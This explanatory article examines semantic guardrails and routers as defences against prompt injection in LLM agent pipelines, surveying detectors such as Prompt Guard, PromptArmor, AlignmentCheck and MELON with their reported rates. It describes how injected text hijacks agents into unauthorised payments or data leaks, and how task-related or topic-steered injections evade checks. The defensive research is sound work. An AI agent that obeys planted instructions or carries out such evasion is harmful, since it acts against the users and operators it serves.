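# Semantic guardrails and semantic routing as defences against prompt injection, and their limits

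## What is prompt injection in an LLM pipeline, and where do semantic checks sit?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and predicts how it should continue. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Such software often runs as a pipeline. One stage sorts incoming text, another summarises it, and another acts on the summary with tools such as a payment system, so an instruction that enters at the first stage can cause harm at the last.

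Two kinds of component in the pipeline judge text by its meaning. A semantic guardrail allows or blocks text depending on whether it looks like an attack. A semantic router works out what a request is about and picks the model, tool or agent to handle it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes guardrails as the most common defence against prompt injection, but an inadequate one. Routers usually serve other purposes, but their choices affect which tools an attacker's text can reach.

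### One stream of tokens

The Twitter user @himbodhisattva coined the term "prompt injection" in May 2022, as Willison (2025) acknowledges. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the same name four months later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which discussed experiments by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to print something else instead of the translation, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks, and got the same result.

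Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program pastes a visitor's name straight into a query, a visitor can enter a "name" that contains a command, and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the query with a placeholder and send the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command. Willison hoped language models might one day accept instructions and data separately in the same way. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

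In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security, warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, points out that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas an LLM has only the "next token". A token is a word or a piece of one. Everything the model reads, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email, arrives as a single sequence of tokens from which the model predicts what comes next. No part of that sequence is guaranteed to be treated only as data.

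Developers label the parts of the sequence with role tags, which mark some text as the user's words and other text as a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect the model's internal processing. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text whose tag and style disagreed. The results mostly followed the style, so text written like a user's message registered as one even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion between roles was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. That is only a correlation, but in a separate experiment, rewording attack texts to remove the imitated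 style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

Experiments therefore support the NCSC's diagnosis. Its forecast that prompt injection may never have a fix like the parameterised query is an expert judgement, which David C hedges. Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. Red Hat describes one technique that transforms the model's internal representation of data tokens to distinguish them from instruction tokens, but it needs extra training and does not yet solve the problem.

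In the meantime, the NCSC advises treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the model can always be confused, the developer should assume that an attacker may gain use of any tool it can call, and should limit what those tools can do. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Semantic guardrails are meant to improve on such filters by checking what a text means as well as which words it contains.

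### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions, as in Goodside's experiments. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. The user is innocent and usually unaware of the attack. The NCSC gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

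Jailbreaking, by contrast, targets the safety rules trained into the model, as when someone coaxes a chatbot into explaining something it should refuse to explain. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. Under his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection occurs only when an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

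The distinction matters when choosing a guardrail because a jailbreak often asks for something obviously objectionable, while an indirect injection may ask for a payment or a forwarded message, which would be ordinary if the right person requested it.

### A customer-service pipeline

Suppose an online shop handles its email with LLMs. A router sorts each incoming message into refunds, deliveries or complaints. A reader, which is an LLM with no tools, summarises the message, and the software stores the summary in a ticket. An agent then acts on the ticket, with one tool for issuing refunds and another for sending email. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task.

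Suppose somebody writes in about a late parcel and includes a passage addressed to whatever software reads the message, hoping to get a refund for an order that never existed. This is indirect injection, since the passage arrives in content that the models read. If the reader carries the substance of that passage into its summary, the agent will find it in the shop's own ticket system, in the shop's own format, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. Greshake and colleagues described a similar risk in 2023, when they warned that one application's model might write an injection into a memory that other applications share.

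The shop's guardrail can't block every request for money, because honest customers ask for refunds too. It has to separate a request addressed to the company from an instruction addressed to the model, and the two can look very much alike. The agent's own instructions make this harder, because they amount to "deal with this ticket", so the ticket's content determines what the agent does. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted tasks by how much the user had specified, and found attacks far more successful where the user named no action and deferred to whatever the content called for.

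David C passes on the rule that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. The shop built its agent to issue refunds, but under this rule the agent should not have an unrestricted refund tool, because the shop would never give one to a stranger who sends an email.

Checks can sit at several places in this pipeline, and each place supplies different text.

| Position of the check | Text it receives | What that text leaves out |
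|---|---|---|
| Guardrail at the inbox | The email as it arrived | The summary, which does not exist yet |
| Router | The email, or a shortened version of it | Everything the later stages will write |
| Guardrail after the reader | The summary, in the reader's wording | The original email, unless the developer passes it along |
| Guardrail on the ticket | The summary plus any notes or order details | Who wrote which part, unless the ticket records it |
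| Guardrail on tool results | Whatever a tool returns to the agent, such as older emails | The rest of the agent's context |
| Check on the agent's next action | The proposed tool call: amount, account, recipient | The reason for the call, unless the developer supplies it |

A developer could also put a second router after the ticket to choose between several agents. This router would read the summary, not the email. Red Hat lists the connections that need protecting in a system of agents (to outside data, internal data, the models and each other) and complains about how complicated the system becomes.

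Some guardrails use a trained classifier, some use another LLM, and some compare embeddings, as many routers also do. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For example, "Where is my parcel?" and "My order hasn't turned up" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close.

### What the percentages measure

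Published tests of these defences report several rates that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the system do what the attacker wanted. The evasion rate is the share of attack texts that a detector labels harmless, whether or not the model then follows them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags as attacks.

Suppose the shop's testers send the same 100 attack emails through the pipeline twice, with a different guardrail at the inbox each time. Guardrail A lets 40 through, and the agent pays out on 6 of them. Guardrail B lets only 10 through, but the agent pays out on 9. On evasion rate B looks four times as good, 10% against 40%. On attack success rate it is worse, 9% against 6%. This can happen if B is excellent at catching clumsy attacks, which the agent would have ignored anyway, and poor at catching the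 fluent ones that work. So long as a blocked email does no harm, the relation is

attack success rate = evasion rate × share of the evading attacks that the agent obeys

which gives 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 for A and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for B. A paper that reports only evasion has measured the first factor.

The number of false positives grows with the volume of genuine email. On a day with 5,000 genuine emails and 5 attacks, even a check with a 2% false positive rate would hold up 100 customers to catch at most 5 attackers.

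The attack success rate depends on how successes are counted. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict version, in which the agent must complete the harmful action with the required details, and a relaxed one that also counts botched attempts. Some researchers give the attacker one try per case and others give several, which raises the rate.

The largest difference, though, is usually in how the testers got their attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Ma and colleagues automated adaptive attacks by having an LLM revise the injected text over a few rounds, using only feedback on whether earlier versions worked. One of the defences they tested was PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI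 model, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

### AgentDojo

Many of the static figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools and made-up data, including places where an attacker can insert text, such as an email or a web page. The agent gets an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, and comes across the injection in the result of a tool call. Pairing 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the user's task and the attacker's each succeeded. The benchmark doesn't use an LLM as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

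In 2024, the strongest version of the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then a leading model. A classifier that scanned every tool result cut the success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent failed at much of its legitimate work.

AgentDojo has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026), but recent models resist nearly all attacks that pursue its standard goals. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with no added defence. Single attempts at AgentDojo's own goals succeeded between 0.0% and 2.2% of the time. The study used plainly worded injections without AgentDojo's attack template, so its results are only loosely comparable with those from 2024. Still, success rates this low leave a guardrail little room for improvement.

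A near-zero attack success rate is also limited evidence that an agent can resist injection. *Render Before Reading* reports a rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but in the logs the model often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The zero may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to make any payment, including one to an attacker. The tasks are also short, averaging about three steps by the count in *AgentDyn* (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases where the injected text overwrites information that the user's task needs, so the agent fails the task even if it resists the injection.

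The choice of attack goals matters at least as much. Most of AgentDojo's attacks have goals unrelated to the user's request, but Gong and colleagues also tested goals close to it. With up to three attempts per case, injections seeking a wrong but task-related outcome succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 1.5% to 5.9% for the standard goals. In one of their banking examples, the injection keeps the user's recurring payment and its recipient but raises the amount from 50 to 51. The shop's equivalent would be paying slightly too much to a customer who is owed a refund.

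## How does a semantic guardrail decide that a text is an attack?

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the pattern rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The rules, which look for known attack phrases, caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect injections, which lack such phrases.

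Semantic guardrails are meant to catch the rest. Developers build them in five main ways, which differ in cost and in how much information the guardrail has besides the text.

### Similarity to known phrases

The cheapest guardrail compares embeddings. The developer writes a list of denied phrases, and an embedding model converts each phrase into its embedding, or vector. When a message arrives, the same model converts that too. The guardrail then calculates the cosine of the angle between the message's vector and each phrase's vector:

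cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of a. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The guardrail blocks the message if its score against any denied phrase reaches a threshold that the developer chooses.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this invented example uses two. The denied phrase is at (1, 0), the threshold is 0.8, and a paraphrased attack is at (0.9, 0.44). The dot product a · b is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.44 = 0.9, and both vectors have a length of about 1, so the score is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the message. The guardrail does less well on two other messages.

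| Message | Vector | Score | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the denied phrase | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.90 | Block (right) |
| An attacker's instruction worded as office routine | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.50 | Allow (wrong) |
| A harmless question about attacks | (0.85, 0.53) | 0.85 | Block (wrong) |

Raising the threshold to 0.88 would let the harmless question through and still stop the paraphrase. But no threshold can sort all three texts correctly. The attack worded as office routine scores lower than the harmless question, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also blocks the question. This happens because cosine similarity mostly reflects a text's topic, so a harmless question about attacks can score higher than a malicious instruction to update a customer's bank details.

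WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* is a commercial version of this method, built into a gateway between an application and its model. It also accepts a list of allowed phrases, and blocks any message that isn't close enough to at least one of them. Both thresholds start at 0.65, and WSO2 advises developers to adjust them after seeing what gets blocked. An allow list suits a chatbot that should only discuss programming, but it would do little to protect the online shop's inbox, because an email about a late parcel is still mostly about the parcel even if it contains an injection.

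The method takes very little code. LMQL's *Defending Against Prompt Injections*, a tutorial for a language for programming LLMs, uses five denied sentences and a threshold of 0.7. When a message matches, the program replaces it with a stock instruction, so the model never receives the original. A longer list should catch more attacks, and *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the handwritten list with a database of recorded attacks. Its system can also report which stored attack a message matched, which helps whoever reviews blocked messages.

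Unlike keyword matching, similarity matching can catch a reworded attack that shares no words with the original. It is hard to say how often it does so in practice, because neither WSO2 nor LMQL gives a detection rate, and the table in which Rao and colleagues compare individual defences has no row for their attack database. LMQL acknowledges that a motivated attacker can get around the check. The main reason, which Munirathinam identifies, is that an attack unlike anything in the store has nothing to match.

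### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns to tell attacks from harmless text using examples, so the developer doesn't have to list the attacks in advance. Developers collect a large number of texts labelled "attack" or "harmless" and adjust a small language model until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier then scores each new text, and the guardrail blocks any that score above a threshold. Many of these classifiers start from DeBERTa, a family of language models small enough to check each message in a fraction of a second.

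Meta's Prompt Guard, released in 2024, is a classifier with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and separate labels for direct jailbreaks and indirect injections (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which presents Meta's open-source set of guardrails for agents, explains that this first version raised too many false alarms when it tried to detect hijacked goals in general. It had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Prompt Guard 2 therefore looks only for explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as commands to override instructions or formatting that imitates the application's own prompts.

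On Meta's private English test set, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while the first version caught 21.2% at the same rate. The two versions are almost identical on a common overall measure, the chance that the classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. The first version scored 0.987 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.980. The improvement is at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags only one harmless text in a hundred. A guardrail for a busy inbox has to use a threshold that strict.

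The 97.5% result is for jailbreaking techniques, though, and a polite instruction to issue a refund contains none. Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested Prompt Guard 2 on recordings of ten models working through AgentDojo. It cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the agents' success at their legitimate tasks fell only slightly, from 47.7% to 47.0%. That is a good result for a check that takes so little compute, but the recordings contained only one style of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that the classifier may not be enough against a wider range.

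A classifier can in principle catch new wordings that no keyword or phrase list contains, but it may still learn to rely on keywords. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined the second version of a detector from the security company Protect AI, then among the best on a benchmark called PINT, and found that it gave too much weight to the word "ignore". Both this detector and Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged a harmless sentence because it contained that word. The same study introduced NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, and a classifier designed not to rely on such words. That classifier, now called PIGuard, is the one that stopped every static attack in the AutoDojo experiments.

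Rao and colleagues use an even simpler classifier. It represents a text by its words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts. A linear support vector machine then separates attacks from harmless prompts with a straight-line boundary. This is closer to a keyword list with learned weights, though they call it semantic. The classifier was 93.4% accurate on more than 2,000 held-out prompts.

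The paper's other headline figure is a specificity of 96.5%, which here means the share of attacks that the classifier blocked. Specificity usually means the share of harmless texts that a detector leaves alone, but Rao and colleagues treat "harmless" as the positive class. The classifier also blocked about 13% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, it would block about 650 of the 5,000 genuine emails the shop receives that day. About nine in ten of the attacks in their collection are jailbreaks, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks injections hidden in documents.

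### Asking a general language model

A developer can also skip the training and simply ask a capable LLM whether a text contains an injection. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, do this in three steps:

1. The guardrail gives an ordinary LLM the result of a tool call, such as an email or a list of transactions, and asks whether it contains an injected instruction.
2. If the LLM answers yes, the guardrail asks it to copy out the injected passage.
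3. A short program finds that passage in the original and deletes it, and the agent carries on with what is left.

The program searches for the words of the passage in order and allows any characters between them, because LLMs often change spacing or punctuation when they copy text. If the program deletes only the passage instead of blocking the whole text, the customer's complaint about the late parcel would still reach the shop's agent.

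Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with four styles of attack. With GPT-4o as the guard, the false positive rate was 0.07% and the evasion rate was 0.23%. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, the figures were 0.56% and 0.13%, and the attack success rate was 0%, compared with 54.53% when the agent had no defence. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so the same model that attackers could hijack more than half the time could detect nearly all of the attacks when asked to.

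The result depends heavily on the guard model. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of attacks. Shi and colleagues added a definition to the prompt, which cut missed attacks to 15.74% but raised the false positive rate to 11.24%. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, was useless in both of its modes, flagging 62.57% of clean texts when it answered straight away and missing 75.71% of attacks when it reasoned first. A model from the same family with 32 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4.1.

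Memorisation probably doesn't explain the models' results, even though AgentDojo is public. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations came close.

A general model can use what it has learned about language and fraud to recognise an instruction that lacks the usual attack vocabulary but is obviously out of place in, for example, a list of transactions. Shi and colleagues add that when the text has no suspicious wording, the guard can check whether it conflicts with the user's task. Two other guardrails use this check as their main test.

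### Comparing the text with the task

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) observes that attackers can change their wording endlessly but always want the model to do something it wasn't supposed to do. Its guardrail uses an LLM to summarise the developer's instructions as one or more tasks of two to five words each, such as "email management". It does the same with the incoming text, which might yield "send email" and "send API token" (an API token is a kind of password for software). The LLM then labels each pair of tasks as related or unrelated. Sending an email is related to email management, but sending an API token isn't, so the guardrail reports an injection.

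The comparison uses only these short summaries, so the attacker's wording shouldn't affect the result, and neither should a story or a plea for help wrapped around the request. A keyword filter has trouble with all three.

With GPT-5-mini, PromptSleuth had a false positive rate of 0.08% and an evasion rate of 0.07% on a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built themselves. On AgentDojo, the rates were 2.40% and 3.40%. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini caught attacks just as well on their benchmark but flagged 14.46% of harmless texts, often because it misclassified task-like passages in the data as requests. GPT-5-mini was slow, averaging 13.6 seconds per call, against 5.6 seconds for a trivial question to the same model.

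The weakness lies in how the guardrail judges whether tasks are "related". Wang and colleagues found that the summariser may treat "write an email" and "send an email" as the same task, although an application might permit only the first. The problem is worse for the shop, because an injection that asks for a refund perfectly matches the permitted task "handle refunds".

AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, applies the comparison to what the agent does. After each step, a guard model receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps, and the action the agent has just chosen, along with its stated reasoning. The guard model writes an observation and a line of thought, then concludes whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't set. In one example, the user asks for feedback on two websites. The guard model accepts the agent's visit to one of them, then flags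 its attempt to open a third site that the user never mentioned.

Checking the agent's behaviour catches attacks that no filter on incoming text could recognise, because the injected sentence may look ordinary until the agent acts on it. Agents often make this easier by stating their reasons, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. Chennabasappa and colleagues keep the raw tool results away from the guard model, since an injection in them could hijack the guard as well.

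On Meta's own benchmark of 600 scenarios, half of them attacks, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The guard model was Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's larger open models. On the AgentDojo recordings, AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, and adding Prompt Guard 2 lowered it to 1.75%. With both checks in place, the agents' success rate at legitimate tasks fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as prevented if either check raised an alarm at any point in a recording. An alarm raised after the harmful action, such as a money transfer, would presumably count too, so the attack success rate in live use could be higher.

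Under AlignmentCheck's prompt, the guard model must also give the agent the benefit of the doubt. An action related to the user's request doesn't count as misaligned, even if it doesn't directly serve the request. Without a rule like this, the guard would constantly interrupt agents taking reasonable detours. But the rule means AlignmentCheck would probably not stop an agent that refunds a customer slightly too much, because the refund is closely related to the agent's ticket.

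### Running the text to see what it does

The last approach feeds the text to a model and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, rather than using a model to classify the text.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use a secret key, a random string of seven characters. Their detector tells a model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the suspect text. If the text is harmless, the model should repeat the key. If the text contains an injection, the model is likely to follow it and forget about the key. In symbols, for a detection model g, an instruction d, a key k and a text x:

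x is an attack if k does not appear in g(d + x)

The attacker can't just add the key to the text, because the defender picks it at random.

An ordinary model isn't gullible enough for this, since it will sometimes repeat the key despite the injection. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detection model to be easier to hijack. They set this up as a game in rounds. A simulated attacker first searches for a text x that does well on two counts at once, by maximising

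−ℓ(k, g(d + x)) − α × ℓ(y, f(t + x))

where ℓ measures how far a model's output is from a desired output. The first term rewards texts that leave the key intact, and so evade the detector. The second rewards texts that make the application's own model f, working under its normal instruction t, produce the attacker's desired output y. The number α sets the balance between the two. Training then adjusts g so that it loses the key on these texts but still repeats it on clean ones, and the next round begins.

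Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 35,700 attack texts, covering seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and nine kinds of attack. The false positive rate rounded to 0.00, and the average evasion rate was at most 0.01 for every combination of attack and injected task. Because the detector reacts to a text's effect on a model, it can catch an injection with unfamiliar wording, or even a string of apparent gibberish found by automated search.

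A semantic guardrail is worse at detecting attacks when the attacker's task is the same as the application's. For example, someone who wants to get spam past a model that filters it only has to make the message look innocent, without giving the model a new task.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs a similar test on the agent itself. Its premise is that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request, so removing the request should not change the action. At each step, MELON runs the agent twice. The normal run has the user's request and everything the agent has read so far. The masked run replaces the request with a neutral prompt to summarise that material and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce a similar tool call, such as a payment to the same account, MELON stops the agent before it makes the call.

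MELON compares two tool calls by turning each into a short description, embedding both descriptions and taking the cosine of the embeddings. It raises an alarm if the result is above 0.8. The phrase-list guardrail uses the same formula, but the threshold matters much less here. When Zhu and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 0.9, the attack success rate stayed at around 1%, probably because the masked run usually makes no tool calls unless it finds an instruction. MELON also stores the calls from earlier masked runs, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked run has no user task and starts the attacker's immediately.

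With an agent running on GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four attacks on AgentDojo from 16.06% to 0.24%. It catches injections that look like legitimate requests, provided they cause a tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed and found that nearly three-quarters worked through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON also doubles the number of model calls.

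MELON's false positive rate was 9.28%, or 9 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks and shouldn't count as errors. That may be fair for an unknown website, but the shop's agent is instructed to handle whatever the ticket contains. When MELON reruns the agent without that instruction, the agent may well propose the same refund for an honest customer, so MELON would block the refund.

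The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns an extended version that averages the verdicts of n different masking prompts. If the average similarity is μ for harmless runs and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

For μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this comes to about 0.03%. A matching bound applies to missed attacks. The formula assumes that the 100 verdicts are independent, which is unlikely when one model produces them all from the same text. Few developers would also pay for 100 extra runs per step.

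### The same guardrails in other researchers' tests

All the results so far come from the people who built the guardrails, and mostly from static tests. Some guardrails also appear as competitors in each other's papers, and they tend to do worse there. These are the published figures for AgentDojo:

| Guardrail | Tested by | False positive rate | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | Shi and colleagues | 28.41% | 22.03% |
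| DataSentinel | Shi and colleagues | 0.10% | 48.78% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | Shi and colleagues, who built it | 0.56% | 0.13% |
| PromptArmor | Wang and colleagues | 3.64% | 11.67% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | Wang and colleagues, who built it | 2.40% | 3.40% |

DataSentinel missed almost no attacks in the short language tasks its developers used to train and test it, but it missed nearly half of those in an agent's tool results, which are a different kind of text.

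PromptArmor's decline is smaller and may partly reflect a weaker guard model, since Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1-mini. The choice of attacks also matters. PromptArmor missed 35% of attacks on the hardest part of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which mixes several tasks in one text and adds techniques such as emotional pressure.

Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for injections, using their own prompt, and it missed at least 21% of them. Their detector halts the agent whenever it finds an attack, so the agent completes a task only when the detector has missed one. The agent completed 39.6% of its tasks under an attack that marks the injected instruction only as a to-do item, compared with 11% to 17% under the other three attacks, which use more obvious markers. PromptArmor's main test included those three styles, but not the to-do attack.

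The false positive rates aren't all in the same unit either. Shi and colleagues count the share of clean tool results that a detector flags, while Zhu and colleagues count the share of tasks in which it raises a false alarm. A classifier of the same type as Protect AI's has a rate of 28.41% per tool result and 61.86% per task. These figures are compatible, because if a task involves three tool results and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.2841)³, or about 63%. By the same arithmetic, PromptArmor's 0.56% becomes about 1.7% per task, and the rate is higher for longer tasks.

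## How does a semantic router choose a path, and can an attacker steer it?

A semantic router uses much of the same machinery as a semantic guardrail, but in its basic form it lets every message through.

### Matching a request to a route

In the basic method, described in *When to Reason* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the router has a few example messages for each route, such as "Where is my parcel?" for deliveries. It compares the embedding of an incoming message with the embeddings of these examples, as a phrase-list guardrail does with denied phrases. Each route gets the score of its best-matching example, and the router picks the route with the highest score.

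If e is the request's vector and u(r, i) is the vector of example i for route r, then

score(r) = max over i of cos(e, u(r, i))

Some messages fit no route, so developers usually add a threshold. If even the best score falls below it, the router sends the message to a fallback. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.60, the online shop's router might treat three emails like this:

| Email | Refunds | Deliveries | Complaints | Route |
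|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My parcel hasn't arrived" | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.57 | Deliveries |
| "My parcel never came, so I want my money back" | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 | Deliveries |
| "Do you sell gift cards?" | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Fallback |

The second email belongs on two routes, and the router chooses between them on a score difference of 0.02. The next stage can't take into account how close the scores were unless the developer passes them along.

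The choice of fallback affects security. If unmatched emails go to a general assistant with access to every tool, the most unusual messages reach an agent that can use any of those tools. Sending them to a model without tools or to a human would be safer, though a human costs more.

A trained classifier can choose the route instead. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to separate questions that need step-by-step reasoning from those that don't. Compared with sending every question straight to the same model, their router raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, from 48.33% to 58.57% and cut token use by 48.5%. The router also had classifiers for jailbreaks and personal data, but the experiments measured only accuracy, speed and token use.

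A developer can also let an LLM choose the path. The LLM receives the request and a description of each available agent, then names the agent that should handle the request. AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, can route this way. This method makes it easy to add an agent, but it also gives outsiders another way to influence the choice.

| Router | What a new route requires | Whose text can affect the choice |
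|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A few example messages | The sender's |
| Trained classifier | Labelled data and more training | The sender's |
| LLM that reads descriptions | A written description | The sender's, and that of whoever wrote the descriptions |

### vLLM Semantic Router

vLLM is widely used open-source software for running LLMs, and vLLM Semantic Router is a companion project that sits in front of a collection of models. Its early versions used a classifier with 14 subject categories, such as mathematics and business.

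vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* explains why the developers found this too crude. Suppose a user asks for urgent help with a security flaw in some login code. The classifier labels the request "computer science" and the router picks a general coding model. The label leaves out the urgency and the security risk, either of which might call for a different model or extra checks.

The developers therefore replaced the single label with several signals, which the router combines using rules. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen types of signal, including the language of the request and the role of the user. Each signal has a match result (yes or no) and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

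The topic signals work much as described above, using either embeddings or a classifier. For jailbreaks, a category in which the project includes prompt injection, the developer can choose between two detectors. One is a trained classifier with an adjustable threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool, to keep false alarms down. The other detector compares a message m with a list of attacks J and a list of harmless messages B:

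δ(m) = max over j in J of cos(m, j) − max over b in B of cos(m, b)

By default, the signal matches if δ is at least 0.10. The subtraction should help with harmless questions about attacks, which a plain list of denied phrases tends to block. Such a question may be close to an example in J, but if the developer has put a similar question in B, the two scores roughly cancel out. The detector can also score every user message in a conversation and keep the highest result, which helps against an attacker who escalates gradually.

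The personal-data signal examines each token separately, so it can find a name or card number anywhere in a message. Developers can exempt some kinds of data, so a medical application might accept patients' names but block their social security numbers.

Rules then combine the signals with AND, OR and NOT, and each rule has a priority. The shop's rules might look like this:

| Priority | Condition | Action |
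|---|---|---|
| 300 | The jailbreak signal matches | Send a fixed refusal without calling a model |
| 200 | The message contains a card number | Use a model on the shop's own servers |
| 100 | The topic is refunds | Use the refund agent |
| – | No rule matches | Use an assistant without tools |

If several rules match, the one with the highest priority wins, so the order of the rules affects security. If the developer swapped the priorities of the first and third rules, an email that matched both would go to the refund agent despite the alarm. To save time, the router computes only the signals that some rule uses, so the jailbreak detector doesn't run unless a rule uses it.

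An earlier version of this design had a worse problem because it attached jailbreak detection to individual routes. In vLLM's example of an IT helpdesk, only the route for urgent security questions includes the check. The routes for code reviews, software architecture questions and general support requests don't, so the detector would never scan an injection in an ordinary-looking support request. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the detector runs alongside the other signals, before the router picks a route.

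Developers hope to improve security by using the router to refuse off-topic or dangerous requests before any model reads them, and to keep risky requests away from powerful models and tools. For example, a healthcare company could restrict sensitive queries to models on its own premises. vLLM lists "enterprise-grade security" as a result of using the router in financial services, but gives no measurements to support this.

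Both benefits are plausible for some messages. The shop's router can easily turn away someone who wants help with a history essay. It can also send delivery questions to an agent that has no refund tool, so that a refund demand hidden in an email about a late parcel reaches an agent that can't pay anyone. But the attacker also chooses the topic of the email, and can write about a refund instead so that the router sends it to an agent that has the refund tool.

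### One label for a mixed message

An attacker who does this doesn't need the router to misclassify the email. The email is mostly about a refund, so the refund route is the right one for most of its text, and the router sends the injection there with the rest.

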